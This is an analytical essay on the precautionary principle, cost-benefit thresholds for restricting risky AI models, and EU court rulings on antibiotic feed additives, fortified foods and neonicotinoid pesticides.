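Their conclusion rests partly on legitimacy. They write that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so people who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

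The statistical part of this argument is strong and should make regulators wary of a bare number, but the policy conclusion is less secure. Hickman (2024), who works for the prediction platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still be useful for policy. One reason to agree is that officials can't avoid the comparison by refusing to name a number. If they reject the delay because it costs too much, they are acting as though p were below 0.4%, with no better basis than the people who put it higher. A reader commenting on the essay also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI would probably *increase* existential risk, which is hard to justify if the probabilities are unknowable.

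Their argument is also about extinction, and it has less force against narrower risks whose steps people can study separately. In the virus case, evaluators can test whether the model's advice works, and biosecurity specialists know something about how often people try to make such weapons. In 1975, a study for the US nuclear regulator similarly broke reactor accidents down into component failures and gave each a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, want to adapt such methods to AI but acknowledge the difficulty. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail, whereas a general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings, and few methods exist for putting probabilities on catastrophic AI scenarios. Errors also multiply across the steps of a scenario, so if each of four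 estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81.

However, analysts don't need an exact probability to use the threshold formula. They only need to know whether the probability is above or below p*. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* therefore recommends break-even analysis when analysts can give a range. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. If analysts can say only that p is between 1% and 5%, the delay is worth its cost. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, they can't tell whether the delay is worthwhile, but they can still recommend the reporting duty. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a much bigger obstacle to expensive measures than to cheap ones.

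### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The formula becomes unreliable in another way as the possible loss grows. If L is €100 trillion, the threshold for the same delay falls to 0.004%, or one chance in 25,000. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which makes L so large that almost any probability above zero would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Druzin and colleagues start from the claim that the risk of extinction is not zero, but for any finite loss, a costly measure is justified only if the probability exceeds p*.

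An unlimited loss would also justify opposite policies. Someone can always imagine a small chance that delaying AI leads to extinction, perhaps because a careful developer falls behind a reckless one. In the formula, e is negative for a delay that makes catastrophe more likely, so no probability of harm is high enough to justify it. When L is huge, even slight doubt about whether a measure helps or hurts can outweigh everything else.

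Small probabilities still matter. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although the expected toll is one death. He also describes a choice between losing $20 for certain and running a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has a slightly lower expected loss, $19.80, but most people prefer the certain loss, for the same reason that they buy insurance. The threshold formula doesn't account for that preference, so it recommends less caution than many people want.

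*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that could support extra caution. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known, and ambiguity aversion means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can state them precisely. Either would lower p*, but how far depends on a society's values, which tests of a model can't determine.

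A minimum standard of plausibility keeps purely fanciful threats out of the formula. An authority that applies one disregards threats with no scientific support, however terrible they sound. The EU courts apply such a standard when they refuse to let a restriction rest on conjecture.

### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

In 2002, Sunstein mainly criticized a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Even with a minimal plausibility requirement, he thinks the principle fails because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A country that gives up nuclear power as too dangerous will probably burn more coal, which adds to air pollution and global warming. Requiring long trials of a new medicine protects patients from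 its side effects but leaves others to die without it. In the virus case, the strong principle would forbid releasing the model without filters, and would also forbid the filters if they might delay a vaccine.

Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses from a new technology more keenly than the benefits they would miss without it, and they focus more on dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to think of nature as benign.

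This objection to the strong principle seems right, but it has much less force against the version in the European Commission's guidelines, which ask officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The threshold formula also avoids this objection, because C includes the vaccine delay. But C may be very uncertain. In Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water, a stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between six lives and more than a hundred, or about $2 million to $33 million per life. The range was this wide even though scientists have studied arsenic for far longer than any AI model.

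Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He calls them truisms, but useful ones, because companies and some voters demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until they could be sure it was a problem. Critics of the principle pose a dilemma in which the weak version is trivial and the strong one is incoherent.

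### Gardiner's conditions

One solution is to keep the demanding version but restrict when it applies. Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing on climate change, borrows three conditions from John Rawls, who used them to say when it is reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to doubt them. They must care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. And some of the outcomes they face must be unacceptable.

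Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets all three conditions. On the condition about gains, he cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that, at that cost, Americans' incomes would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Where the conditions hold, Sunstein's paralysis does not arise, because the precaution gives up little and the alternative might be catastrophic. Gardiner adds that critics of the principle are often really objecting to its use in cases that don't meet the conditions.

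For AI, whether Gardiner's approach supports a precaution depends mostly on the condition about gains. A reporting duty or a brief pause for testing could meet it, but an order to withdraw the most capable models could not, since many people care a great deal about what those models might do for medicine and for their incomes. The approach therefore supports precautions that give up little when probabilities are unknown, but it doesn't help with decisions about precautions that would sacrifice large benefits.

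Steel considers this a serious weakness. The decision is easy under such restrictive conditions, and rules that normally conflict with maximin give the same answer, so the easy case doesn't show which rule to follow when costs are higher. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, denying that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even about the standard environmental examples. The charge of triviality matters less in a regulatory dispute than in philosophy, because developers may well contest even a duty that costs them little on the ground that nobody has proved the danger.

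### Steel's test of consistency

Steel wants a principle that also works when precautions have serious downsides. He argues that requiring a minimum level of evidence is not enough to prevent incoherence, because the evidence that a precaution is harmful may reach that level too. If there is respectable evidence that a model helps terrorists and that withdrawing it would lead to deaths, a principle with this requirement still recommends both withdrawing the model and leaving it alone.

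Steel's own account of the precautionary principle leaves open how much evidence is required, what kind of harm is covered and what precaution is recommended, so each application has to specify them. The precaution must then be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

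Suppose the Commission adopts this version of the precautionary principle: "if there is some scientific evidence that a model will cause irreversible harm, restrict it". If there is similar evidence that patients would die because hospitals lost access to the model, the same rule counts against withdrawing it. Filters that let vetted researchers through might be consistent with the rule, provided nobody has comparable evidence that the filters would cause deaths. The Commission could then compare the costs of different filters. It would also have to say how much protection it wants, since otherwise it would always choose the least costly measure, however little that achieved. Steel's example of a measure that fails the consistency test is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war in those circumstances, the principle cannot justify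 one.

The consistency test needs no probabilities, so it is more usable than the threshold formula when data are poor. But it is also coarser, because two harms can both have "some scientific evidence" behind them when one is a thousand times more likely than the other. An authority that treated them alike would reject many worthwhile precautions. Raising the required level of evidence until only the likelier harm qualifies would solve that problem, but the authority would again have to judge roughly how likely each harm is.

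Steel also holds that authorities should avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The threshold formula would become such a rule if the Commission refused to order anything until someone produced a reliable value for p, because developers could then block every order by disputing the estimate. The Commission could instead calculate that the delay is worthwhile if p is above 0.4%, and then ask whether the scientific evidence makes a probability that high a reasonable estimate.

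## When EU courts treat a risk as more than conjecture

EU judges ask whether scientific data support an authority's suspicion well enough to make it more than a guess, but they don't require the authority to name a probability. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, developed most of this test in two cases about antibiotics in animal feed, both decided on 11 September 2002. Judges later applied the same test to other products, including pesticides suspected of harming bees.

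### The ban on virginiamycin

For many years farmers added very low doses of antibiotics to animal feed because the animals then grew faster and ate less before slaughter. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Critics feared that the practice would eventually make some human infections harder to treat. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so livestock on constant low doses may end up carrying mostly resistant bacteria. Those bacteria can reach people through food and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans. Bacteria that resist virginiamycin may also resist other antibiotics in its family, the streptogramins, including those that doctors prescribe.

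Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a reprint of the court's press release, dates warnings about adding antibiotics to animal feed to the 1970s. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending the practice, immediately or gradually. But nobody had proved that it caused antibiotic resistance in humans.

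Sweden and Denmark pushed the EU to decide on antibiotics in animal feed. As the court explained in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Sweden had joined the EU with permission to keep its own restrictions on these antibiotics until the end of 1998, and the EU had to rule before then on Sweden's request to change the common rules. EU law also let a member state provisionally suspend an authorised additive if new data, or a new evaluation of old data, showed a danger to health. Denmark used that clause to ban the antibiotic virginiamycin.

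Segnana's commentary *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) reports that the Danish Veterinary Laboratory warned that virginiamycin in feed could produce bacteria resistant to all streptogramins, and that this resistance could pass to people. Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so the laboratory accepted that there was no "acute threat to public health". It added that this could change, and that feed use would then make harmful resistance more likely.

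The European Commission consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), the EU's expert body on animal feed. On 10 July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It sympathised with Denmark's concern, but said a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance was passing from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats that gave further evidence that streptogramin resistance could pass from animals to humans. SCAN replied only that the study contained nothing new.

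On 17 December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that doctors also used. It left four others on the market. The Council called the ban an interim protective measure that it could reconsider after further research.

### Why the court upheld the ban

Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban and to suspend it in the meantime. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban because economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to a European Court of Justice (1999) press release. The court ruled on the annulment three years later.

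Pfizer complained that the institutions had tried to exclude all risk and had followed political expediency rather than science. It also disputed that resistance would do much harm, saying that doctors in Denmark had successfully treated infections caused by the bacteria in question. The court answered that the institutions had to assess the risk for the whole Community, and that researchers had observed resistance to antibiotics worldwide. It added that resistance was "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", so the institutions could protect drugs that doctors still rarely used.

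The court also rejected the argument that newer antibiotics could replace the streptogramins, because doctors benefit from having several drugs to choose from. Pfizer pointed out that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weakened immune systems, but the court considered preserving treatments for such patients a legitimate aim.

The remaining question was whether the feed caused resistance in people. The institutions relied on three studies, which Pfizer criticised as inconclusive. The court accepted that the studies did not settle the question, but held that the institutions did not have to wait for more research before deciding. It reasoned that the precautionary principle would lose its purpose if authorities had to wait for the harm to occur.

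This reasoning depends heavily on irreversibility. Resistance persists after farmers stop using an antibiotic, so a ban imposed after SCAN's missing figures arrived might have come too late to keep the drug effective. If resistance quickly disappeared, the Council could have waited for the figures with little harm. The judges decided only that the institutions had made no manifest error in drawing their conclusions, not that Pfizer was wrong about the science.

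### Departing from expert advice

SCAN had an advisory role, so the Council could disagree with it but not ignore it. According to Times Higher Education, the court required a careful and impartial examination of every relevant aspect of the case, including the reasoning behind the committee's findings. Segnana adds that an institution departing from those findings must give specific reasons, argued at a scientific level at least equal to the committee's. Public worry is therefore not enough to justify rejecting a scientific finding. In a case about human health, an authority may depart from the advice only to protect health.

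The court found that the Council had satisfied these conditions, partly because it had relied mainly on points that SCAN had analysed. The two bodies disagreed more about how much proof a ban required than about the facts. SCAN wanted to know how much resistance was passing from livestock, while the Council was willing to act without knowing. SCAN had also considered only an immediate risk in Denmark, whereas the Council had to consider a long-term risk across the Community. If SCAN had examined the studies and found no sign of transfer, the Council would have needed much stronger scientific reasons to overrule it.

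The court also gave a constitutional reason for letting politicians make the final decision. The judges wrote that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Nobody elects the members of a scientific committee, whereas the European Parliament can hold the Commission to account.

In principle, an authority that has to assess complex scientific facts must get an opinion from the EU committee set up for the purpose, even if the legislation does not require one. It may act without an opinion only in exceptional circumstances, and only with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. SCAN's brief reply on the rat study did not count as an opinion, because the committee had neither followed its own procedure nor given reasons. The institutions had also discussed the study in the Standing Committee, but the court refused to treat that body's view as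 independent advice because it consists of member states' representatives and does not publish its scientific analysis.

No independent EU committee had therefore properly assessed the newest evidence. The court nevertheless found exceptional circumstances, because SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had left the institutions "sufficiently well informed" to take the study into account. The ruling was generous to the Council, which could use the study against Pfizer even though the committee responsible for assessing such studies had dismissed it, however briefly.

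Authorities sometimes lose these disagreements. Lexploria, a legal database, lists a 1998 case in which the same court ruled against the Commission. The Commission had refused to list a substance in its rules on drug residues in food, even though the committee on veterinary medicines had given a favourable opinion. In 2005, however, the Court of Justice found fault with a judgment that had held the Community liable for a delay over the hormone progesterone. According to Lexploria, the lower court had referred only to the expert committee's favourable opinion. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may send scientific questions back for re-examination in delicate cases.

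### A ban without an opinion on the product

Alpharma, the only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area, had a stronger procedural complaint than Pfizer. Bacitracin zinc was another of the four banned antibiotics, but nobody had asked SCAN whether the EU should withdraw it. The Council also had not waited for the findings of an EU working group on antibiotic resistance, which was due to report in mid-1999.

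The court upheld this ban too, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). The institutions could rely on SCAN's opinions about the other banned antibiotics, along with reports on resistance from reliable international, EU and national bodies. The institutions had found that bacitracin zinc belonged to one of the classes of antibiotics with the highest risk of transfer. The court allowed them to treat the class as a whole and ban from animal feed any member that doctors also used.

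Evidence about similar products can justify a measure against a product that experts have studied less closely. The wording of the legislation helped the EU institutions, because it allowed the EU to authorise an additive only if there were no serious health reasons to reserve it for medical use. The court concluded that the institutions could reasonably find such reasons for bacitracin zinc. Alpharma might have done better under a law that required evidence that the particular product was dangerous.

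### The test

The Court of First Instance stated the test in almost the same words in both judgments. Authorities may take precautionary measures without conclusive proof that a risk is real or of how serious the harm would be. But a measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified"; the risk must appear to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

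Authorities may not demand zero risk either. The court pointed out that nobody can prove scientifically that adding an antibiotic to feed carries no risk, now or in the future. If the lack of such proof were enough for a ban, an authority could ban any additive, and the rule against conjecture would have no effect. The court considered a purely hypothetical approach even less appropriate for products that already need authorisation before sale, as feed additives do.

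EU courts judge a measure on the data that the authority had, or should have had, when it acted. A study published years later can't make a lawful ban unlawful, and by the same reasoning it can't justify a ban that was based on a guess. An authority also can't strengthen its case by failing to look for evidence that it could have found.

"Adequately" is not a numerical standard. The court treats risk as a function of probability and lets the authority choose the "critical probability threshold" above which it will act. That threshold resembles p* in the decision formula, except that the authority can set it by political judgement instead of deriving it from costs. Nobody had to show that the probability of harm from virginiamycin exceeded a particular figure, and nobody could have done so without the data that SCAN wanted. Leonelli argues that the court has also followed a quantitative threshold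 approach when challengers complain that a measure protects too little. Leonelli considers that approach legally tenable but unable to do justice to the true nature of the precautionary principle.

A harm's severity or irreversibility can justify a lower threshold, but the authority must still support its claim of risk with data.

### The four components of a risk assessment

An authority needs a scientific risk assessment to show that the data are adequate. The court adopted the usual division of such an assessment into four components, and the evidence on virginiamycin fits them roughly as follows.

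| Component | Question about virginiamycin | Evidence in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can its use in feed produce bacteria that resist streptogramins? | The Danish laboratory warned that it could |
| Hazard characterisation | How bad would that be? | Doctors could lose useful drugs, in a way that is virtually irreversible |
| Exposure assessment | How much resistance passes from animals to people? | Studies supported a link, but SCAN lacked figures on the extent of transfer |
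| Risk characterisation | How likely and how serious is the harm overall? | Nobody could give a full answer, though SCAN saw no immediate risk in Denmark |

The main gap was in the exposure assessment, which left the risk characterisation incomplete too, because it draws on the other three components. The court allows authorities to take measures without a full assessment, "at very short notice if necessary", when the measures appear essential given the level of risk the authorities consider unacceptable. A full assessment may take years of research, and authorities could seldom act on precaution if they always had to finish one first. In each case, they have to weigh acting on the information they have against waiting for better research.

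A risk assessment must be carried out even if missing data make it incomplete. The experts must still use the best available data, including the most recent international research, and give the authority information reliable and cogent enough for it to decide "in full knowledge of the facts".

The experts must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The court linked these standards to the power that precaution gives authorities, who may seriously harm a company's legal interests on the basis of incomplete knowledge. When the scientific evidence isn't enough to show whether a ban was right, judges can still check whether the authority examined the matter carefully and impartially. A company facing such a ban may therefore do better by attacking how the authority gathered its advice than by arguing that the product is safe.

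### National food bans that failed

Governments have lost several cases because they banned fortified food without assessing the risk properly. Norway lost an early one over its ban on Kellogg's cornflakes with added vitamins and iron. Norway is outside the EU but applies many of its trade rules as a member of the European Economic Area, and the EFTA Court handles disputes about how Norway follows them. Nuthall, in *EFTA rules Norway breached rules on fortified cornflake imports*, reports that 100 grams of the cornflakes contained 1 mg of thiamine, 1 mg of riboflavin, 10 mg of niacin and 7 mg of iron.

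After Kellogg's complained, the body that enforces the rules brought *EFTA Surveillance Authority v The Kingdom of Norway*. The EFTA Court ruled on 5 April 2001 that the ban was unlawful, according to Agence Europe's *EFTA Court rules that Norway is not meeting its obligations* (2001). Its reasoning became influential in the EU when the Court of Justice adopted much of it in *Commission v Denmark* (2003).

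Denmark allowed manufacturers to add vitamins and minerals to food in only four situations. They could correct a widespread deficiency, as with iodine in salt, or replace nutrients lost in processing, as with vitamin C in fruit juice. They could also fortify substitutes for traditional foods, such as margarine, and foods for special purposes, such as baby food. Denmark banned all other fortified foods, arguing that its population did not need them.

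The Danish government argued, in precautionary terms, that a danger to health could not be excluded because high doses of vitamins can be harmful, scientists could not say exactly where the danger begins, and nobody can monitor everything a person eats. It added that proving a risk for each food separately was impossible, because nutrients come from many sources and interact in the body.

The Court of Justice accepted much of this. It agreed that member states have particularly wide discretion over substances such as vitamins, which are usually harmful only in excess. It also agreed that authorities may consider the combined effect of several sources of a nutrient, including future sources they can reasonably foresee. The precautionary principle can justify a restriction where studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises.

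Denmark lost because it had banned fortified foods systematically, without distinguishing between vitamins and minerals or between levels of risk. A ban required a detailed, case-by-case assessment of the added nutrients' possible effects, and that assessment could not rest on "purely hypothetical considerations". The assessment could consider nutritional need, but a lack of need could not justify a total ban by itself, because nutrients that people do not need are not necessarily harmful.

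The scientific evidence may have been strong enough for a narrower restriction. Denmark cited studies suggesting that vitamins A, D and B6 could be toxic even in relatively low doses. The Court might well have upheld a ban limited to foods containing those vitamins if Denmark had also assessed how much of them Danes already consumed. Denmark had won a case about nitrates and nitrites in food six months earlier. The Court of Justice announced in *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003) that a member state may keep stricter rules when it considers the risk greater than the EU legislature did.

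Other governments made mistakes similar to Denmark's. The Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands for requiring certain fortified foods to meet a nutritional need, as NutraIngredients reported in *European court tells Netherlands to open up on fortified foods* (2004). It also ruled against France's authorisation procedure for fortified foods, according to Just Food's *ECJ rules French marketing rules for fortified foods illegal*. In *Greenham and Abel* (2004), the Court explained that a country may require authorisation but may refuse it only if a detailed assessment demonstrates a genuine risk, though the size of that risk may remain uncertain.

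Courts still require a specific risk assessment. The EFTA Court (2024) advised Norway's Supreme Court that a veterinary authority could in effect prohibit moving farmed fish between sites if it first made a specific scientific risk assessment and found that fish health justified the prohibition.

These cases on national bans are an imperfect guide to how judges treat EU institutions. A national ban is an exception to the free movement of goods. The Court of Justice interprets such exceptions strictly and requires the government to show that the product poses a "real risk". In *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, the Council exercised a power under EU legislation, and the judges allowed it broad discretion. The rule against conjecture is much the same for national governments and EU institutions, but a thin risk assessment is probably a bigger problem for a national government.

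### A causal mechanism without observed harm

The cases are unclear on whether a risk is more than conjecture when an authority can explain step by step how a product would cause harm, and independent experts find the explanation sound, but nobody has yet seen the harm. *Adjudication and the Precautionary Principle in the EU and the WTO*, a 2007 study from Oslo, identifies how much must be known about causal relationships as apparently the most contentious question in such disputes.

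*Pfizer* gives some support to a permissive reading, under which a suspicion is no longer conjecture once experts have examined the mechanism and found it scientifically credible. Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, so virginiamycin could not yet have deprived their patients of a working treatment. The Danish laboratory was concerned because it predicted that doctors would use the drugs later. The court nevertheless held that institutions need not wait for adverse effects. In *Alpharma*, it let them infer the danger of one antibiotic from what they knew about others.

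A stricter reading of *Pfizer* starts from the court's insistence on data. Nobody had measured how much resistance was being transferred or proved that feed caused it in people, but researchers had already observed resistant bacteria in many countries. The institutions also had three studies supporting the link between feed and human resistance, as well as an experiment in live animals. *Pfizer* therefore doesn't show that judges would accept a chain of reasoning with no experimental support. *Commission v Denmark* suggests that they would not, since the Court of Justice refused to uphold a general ban defended on the ground that danger could not be excluded.

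These two cases also show that observed harm does not decide the outcome. The Council won although nobody had proved that virginiamycin in feed harmed people. It had evidence about the antibiotic it was banning and how resistance to it could spread. Denmark lost even though scientists knew that too much of some vitamins harms people. It had used evidence about certain vitamins to defend a ban on nearly all fortification.

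The stricter reading fits the court's words better, as long as it requires data on the important steps in the mechanism and not on the final harm. Laboratory experiments, animal studies and evidence from closely related products can provide such data. An authority with only a plausible explanation would probably lose, even if experts found nothing wrong with its logic.

It is less clear how many of the steps need data. The prediction that Danish doctors would one day prescribe streptogramins was about human behaviour, and no laboratory could test it. It was also easy to believe, because doctors have an obvious reason to use a drug that works when others fail. Judges might ask for more support if the untested step were less likely, such as someone deciding to build a weapon after getting instructions from an AI model.

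## The standard of proof for restricting a product already in use

A company whose product is already approved can argue that withdrawing approval should require stronger evidence than refusing it in the first place, because experts once found the product acceptable and the company has invested on that basis. Bayer made this argument in a dispute over insecticides and bees. It lost in the EU General Court in 2018 and lost its appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

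### The restrictions of 2013

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often coat onto seeds and the growing plant then absorbs. Between 2006 and 2008 the EU approved three of them: imidacloprid and clothianidin, which Bayer sold, and Syngenta's thiamethoxam. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of products containing them killed honeybee colonies in several countries. The European Commission tightened the conditions of approval in 2010, and in 2011 it asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to check whether the standard method for assessing risks to bees was good enough.

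Three studies in early 2012 added to the concern. In one, researchers fitted honeybees with radio tags and found that many given non-lethal doses of thiamethoxam failed to return to the hive. In another, bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced fewer queens. In the third, exposed bees foraged less. EFSA noted that the concentrations tested were higher than those normally found in nectar, and called for more research.

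The Commission did not wait for that research, and on 25 April 2012 it told EFSA to reassess the three substances by the end of the year. EFSA reported in January 2013 that several authorised uses posed a high acute risk to honeybees. Bees could be exposed to lethal amounts in the dust that drifts when farmers sow treated seed, or in the nectar and pollen of crops such as oilseed rape. With thiamethoxam in maize, the risk came from guttation droplets, which the plants exude and bees may drink.

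EFSA also listed many questions it could not answer. It lacked the data to say whether colonies would survive and develop normally after exposure, although the Commission had specifically asked about this. It could not assess the risk to other pollinators or the risk from residues that pass into the next crop in the same field. For most crops, it did not know whether nectar, pollen or guttation posed a risk.

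Two committees of member states failed to reach a qualified majority for or against restrictions, so the Commission adopted them itself on 24 May 2013. It banned most uses on about 100 crops, including oilseed rape, sunflowers and maize, and all use by amateurs. Farmers could still use the products in greenhouses, on the seeds of winter cereals, and as leaf sprays on many crops after flowering. The Commission promised to start reviewing new evidence within two years.

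Bayer and Syngenta asked the General Court to annul the restrictions, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. After both lost, only Bayer appealed. By then the Commission had replaced the 2013 rules for Bayer's substances with stricter ones, which Bayer did not challenge. The Court of Justice still heard the appeal, because a victory could have supported a claim for damages.

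### Reasonable doubt about the approval criteria

Pesticide makers must prove safety to win approval. But the General Court held that the Commission must prove that the approval criteria are no longer met if it wants to restrict a pesticide before its approval expires, because whoever relies on a legal power has to show that the conditions for using it exist.

However, the Commission has to prove fairly little. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that "may reasonably raise doubts" about whether the substance meets the criteria, but it need not resolve the scientific uncertainty. Since 2011, the criteria have required that a pesticide either result in negligible exposure for honeybees or have no unacceptable effects on colony survival and development. The Commission therefore had to justify a doubt about the safety of colonies, which is much easier than proving that neonicotinoids were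 destroying them.

On appeal, Bayer argued that this standard was too low for substances that had already passed a comprehensive assessment, and that the Commission should have had to demonstrate "serious doubts" based on new data. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the Commission faces no higher requirement of proof for approved substances than for unapproved ones. It reasoned that the pesticide regulation rests on the precautionary principle, which covers substances already on sale as well as new ones.

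Bayer had a point that the court might have addressed more fully. A thorough assessment that found a product acceptable is evidence that it is acceptable, so an official should start from a lower probability of harm. But the official can consider that evidence when deciding whether a doubt is reasonable, without applying a different standard. The assessment's weight should also depend on what the assessors examined. EFSA had found that the standard method left bees' real exposure uncertain and overlooked some issues that mattered to their health.

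The Court of Justice added that once the Commission has produced solid and convincing evidence, the company must demonstrate that the substance meets the criteria. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court on the case, described this as the initial burden of proof reverting to the company. Bayer complained that the General Court had reversed the burden, but formally it had not, because the Commission must still produce its evidence first. In practice, though, the rule meant that gaps in EFSA's conclusions made it harder for Bayer to keep its approvals. If the Commission had been required to prove the danger in full, the same gaps would have weakened the Commission's case.

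### Opening a review

The two courts disagreed about how much evidence the Commission needs before it reopens an approval. The General Court required new studies that raised concerns, though even a relatively small doubt was enough. Repeating what scientists already knew did not count, nor did unfounded suppositions or "political considerations detached from science". Syngenta objected that the 2012 experiments had used artificially high doses, but the court replied that such experiments could still justify a review.

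The Court of Justice held that the General Court had misread the regulation. The Commission may review an approval "at any time", so it does not need new scientific knowledge to begin. The mistake did not help Bayer, because the review had been justified anyway. The more permissive reading also makes practical sense, because a review does not by itself restrict any product and may produce the evidence that shows whether a restriction is necessary.

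To restrict a substance, the Commission needs new data that invalidate the earlier conclusion that the substance met the criteria. A change in the law is not enough. But the data can come from any scientific or technical source, and the General Court accepted that they may concern weaknesses in the old evidence. The court gave the example of the legislature tightening the criteria and the original studies turning out to be too limited to identify all the risks to bees, perhaps because they left out a route of exposure. An authority can therefore rely on newly discovered gaps in earlier tests as well as on new observations of harm.

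### The trade between speed and completeness

Both companies complained that EFSA had worked too fast and without proper instructions. Assessors normally test pesticides in three tiers, first in the laboratory, then in semi-field conditions, and finally in field experiments with a control group. For the newly recognised risks to bees, nobody had yet agreed on how to run the second and third tiers or what results would count as acceptable, so EFSA had to rely mainly on laboratory tests.

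First-tier assessments are deliberately cautious. A standard method is to divide the pesticide applied per hectare, in grams, by the dose that kills half the bees tested, in micrograms per bee. The result is called a hazard quotient, and a value above 50 has traditionally been the threshold for further testing. If the lethal dose is 0.004 micrograms, the quotient reaches 50 at just 0.2 grams per hectare. Syngenta argued that a slight change in one assumed value could completely alter the result, and that EFSA had assumed farmers sowed more treated seed than they did. The General Court answered that EFSA had to use the highest rates that member states had authorised, because farmers might lawfully sow that much.

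The court accepted that this approach could produce "false alarms". With more time, EFSA might have dismissed some of the risks that it could not rule out in 2012. The court described the Commission as having conflicting goals, because it wanted the assessment to be prompt but also comprehensive and accurate (paragraph 309). A better assessment would probably have been possible with no time limit, but the judges only had to ask whether the Commission had chosen a lawful deadline and, if so, whether EFSA had used the knowledge available on that date (paragraph 310).

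To answer the first question, the court estimated how long a better assessment would have taken. Agreed guidance on testing was expected to take about two years. The companies would then need another one or two, since field studies have to be planned in advance and run during a growing season. The total was about four years, or two and a half to three if the companies started from draft guidance. The reasons not to wait were the worrying studies, the earlier colony losses and the importance of pollination, on which 84% of 264 European crop species depend. The court found no manifest error in the Commission's decision that even the shorter wait was too long.

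The estimate was optimistic. When the General Court heard the case in February 2017, almost five years after the Commission had set its deadline, member states had still not approved the guidance. The court did not judge the Commission by this delay, which the Commission could not have known about in 2012. But the delay shows that if a restriction has to wait for agreed test methods, a dispute about the methods can keep the product on the market.

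The Court of Justice endorsed the result in general terms. As in *Pfizer*, the authority does not need an exhaustive risk assessment, and it does not have to postpone a measure merely because studies under way might cast doubt on the existing data. Companies have a right to comment, but they are not entitled to time to carry out new studies. Bayer had sent the Commission a 1,000-page study with its comments in January 2013. The General Court held that the Commission could have its own staff read the study rather than send it to EFSA.

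This is hard on the companies. The burden of proof had returned to them, but the tests that might have met it did not exist, and they could not have finished them before the restrictions took effect. The General Court's best answer is that delay in approving a new pesticide does not expose bees to it, whereas delay in restricting one already in use prolongs their exposure. The promised review also gave the companies a chance to come back with better evidence, though only after losing sales.

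### Indirect evidence and untested uses

The legal criteria protected bee colonies, but EFSA's findings of high risk concerned individual bees. Both sides agreed that losing enough bees could endanger a colony, but they disagreed about how many. The Commission considered losses above 3.5% of a colony's population more than negligible. Bayer cited a figure of 7% from draft guidance, and Syngenta relied on a study by its own employees that put the threshold at over 20%. The General Court held that the Commission could act before scientists had settled the threshold. The Court of Justice agreed, stressing that both sides accepted the link between bee deaths and colony health and disagreed only about its strength.

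The companies also had years of monitoring data from real farms, which they said showed no risk to colonies. Bayer accepted that a correlation between pesticide use and colony losses would not prove causation, but argued that the lack of a correlation proved there was no causal link. The General Court rejected this. Monitoring programmes typically have no unexposed control group, and weather, disease and neighbouring crops all affect the results, so the data can reveal a risk but cannot show that there is none.

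Bayer's inference fails because another factor can hide a real effect. For example, if farmers who use the pesticide also happen to have healthier hives, the two influences may cancel out. Still, a large body of monitoring data without a single warning sign is some evidence of safety. The court also accepted that consistently reassuring data could cast doubt on worrying studies, though not refute them.

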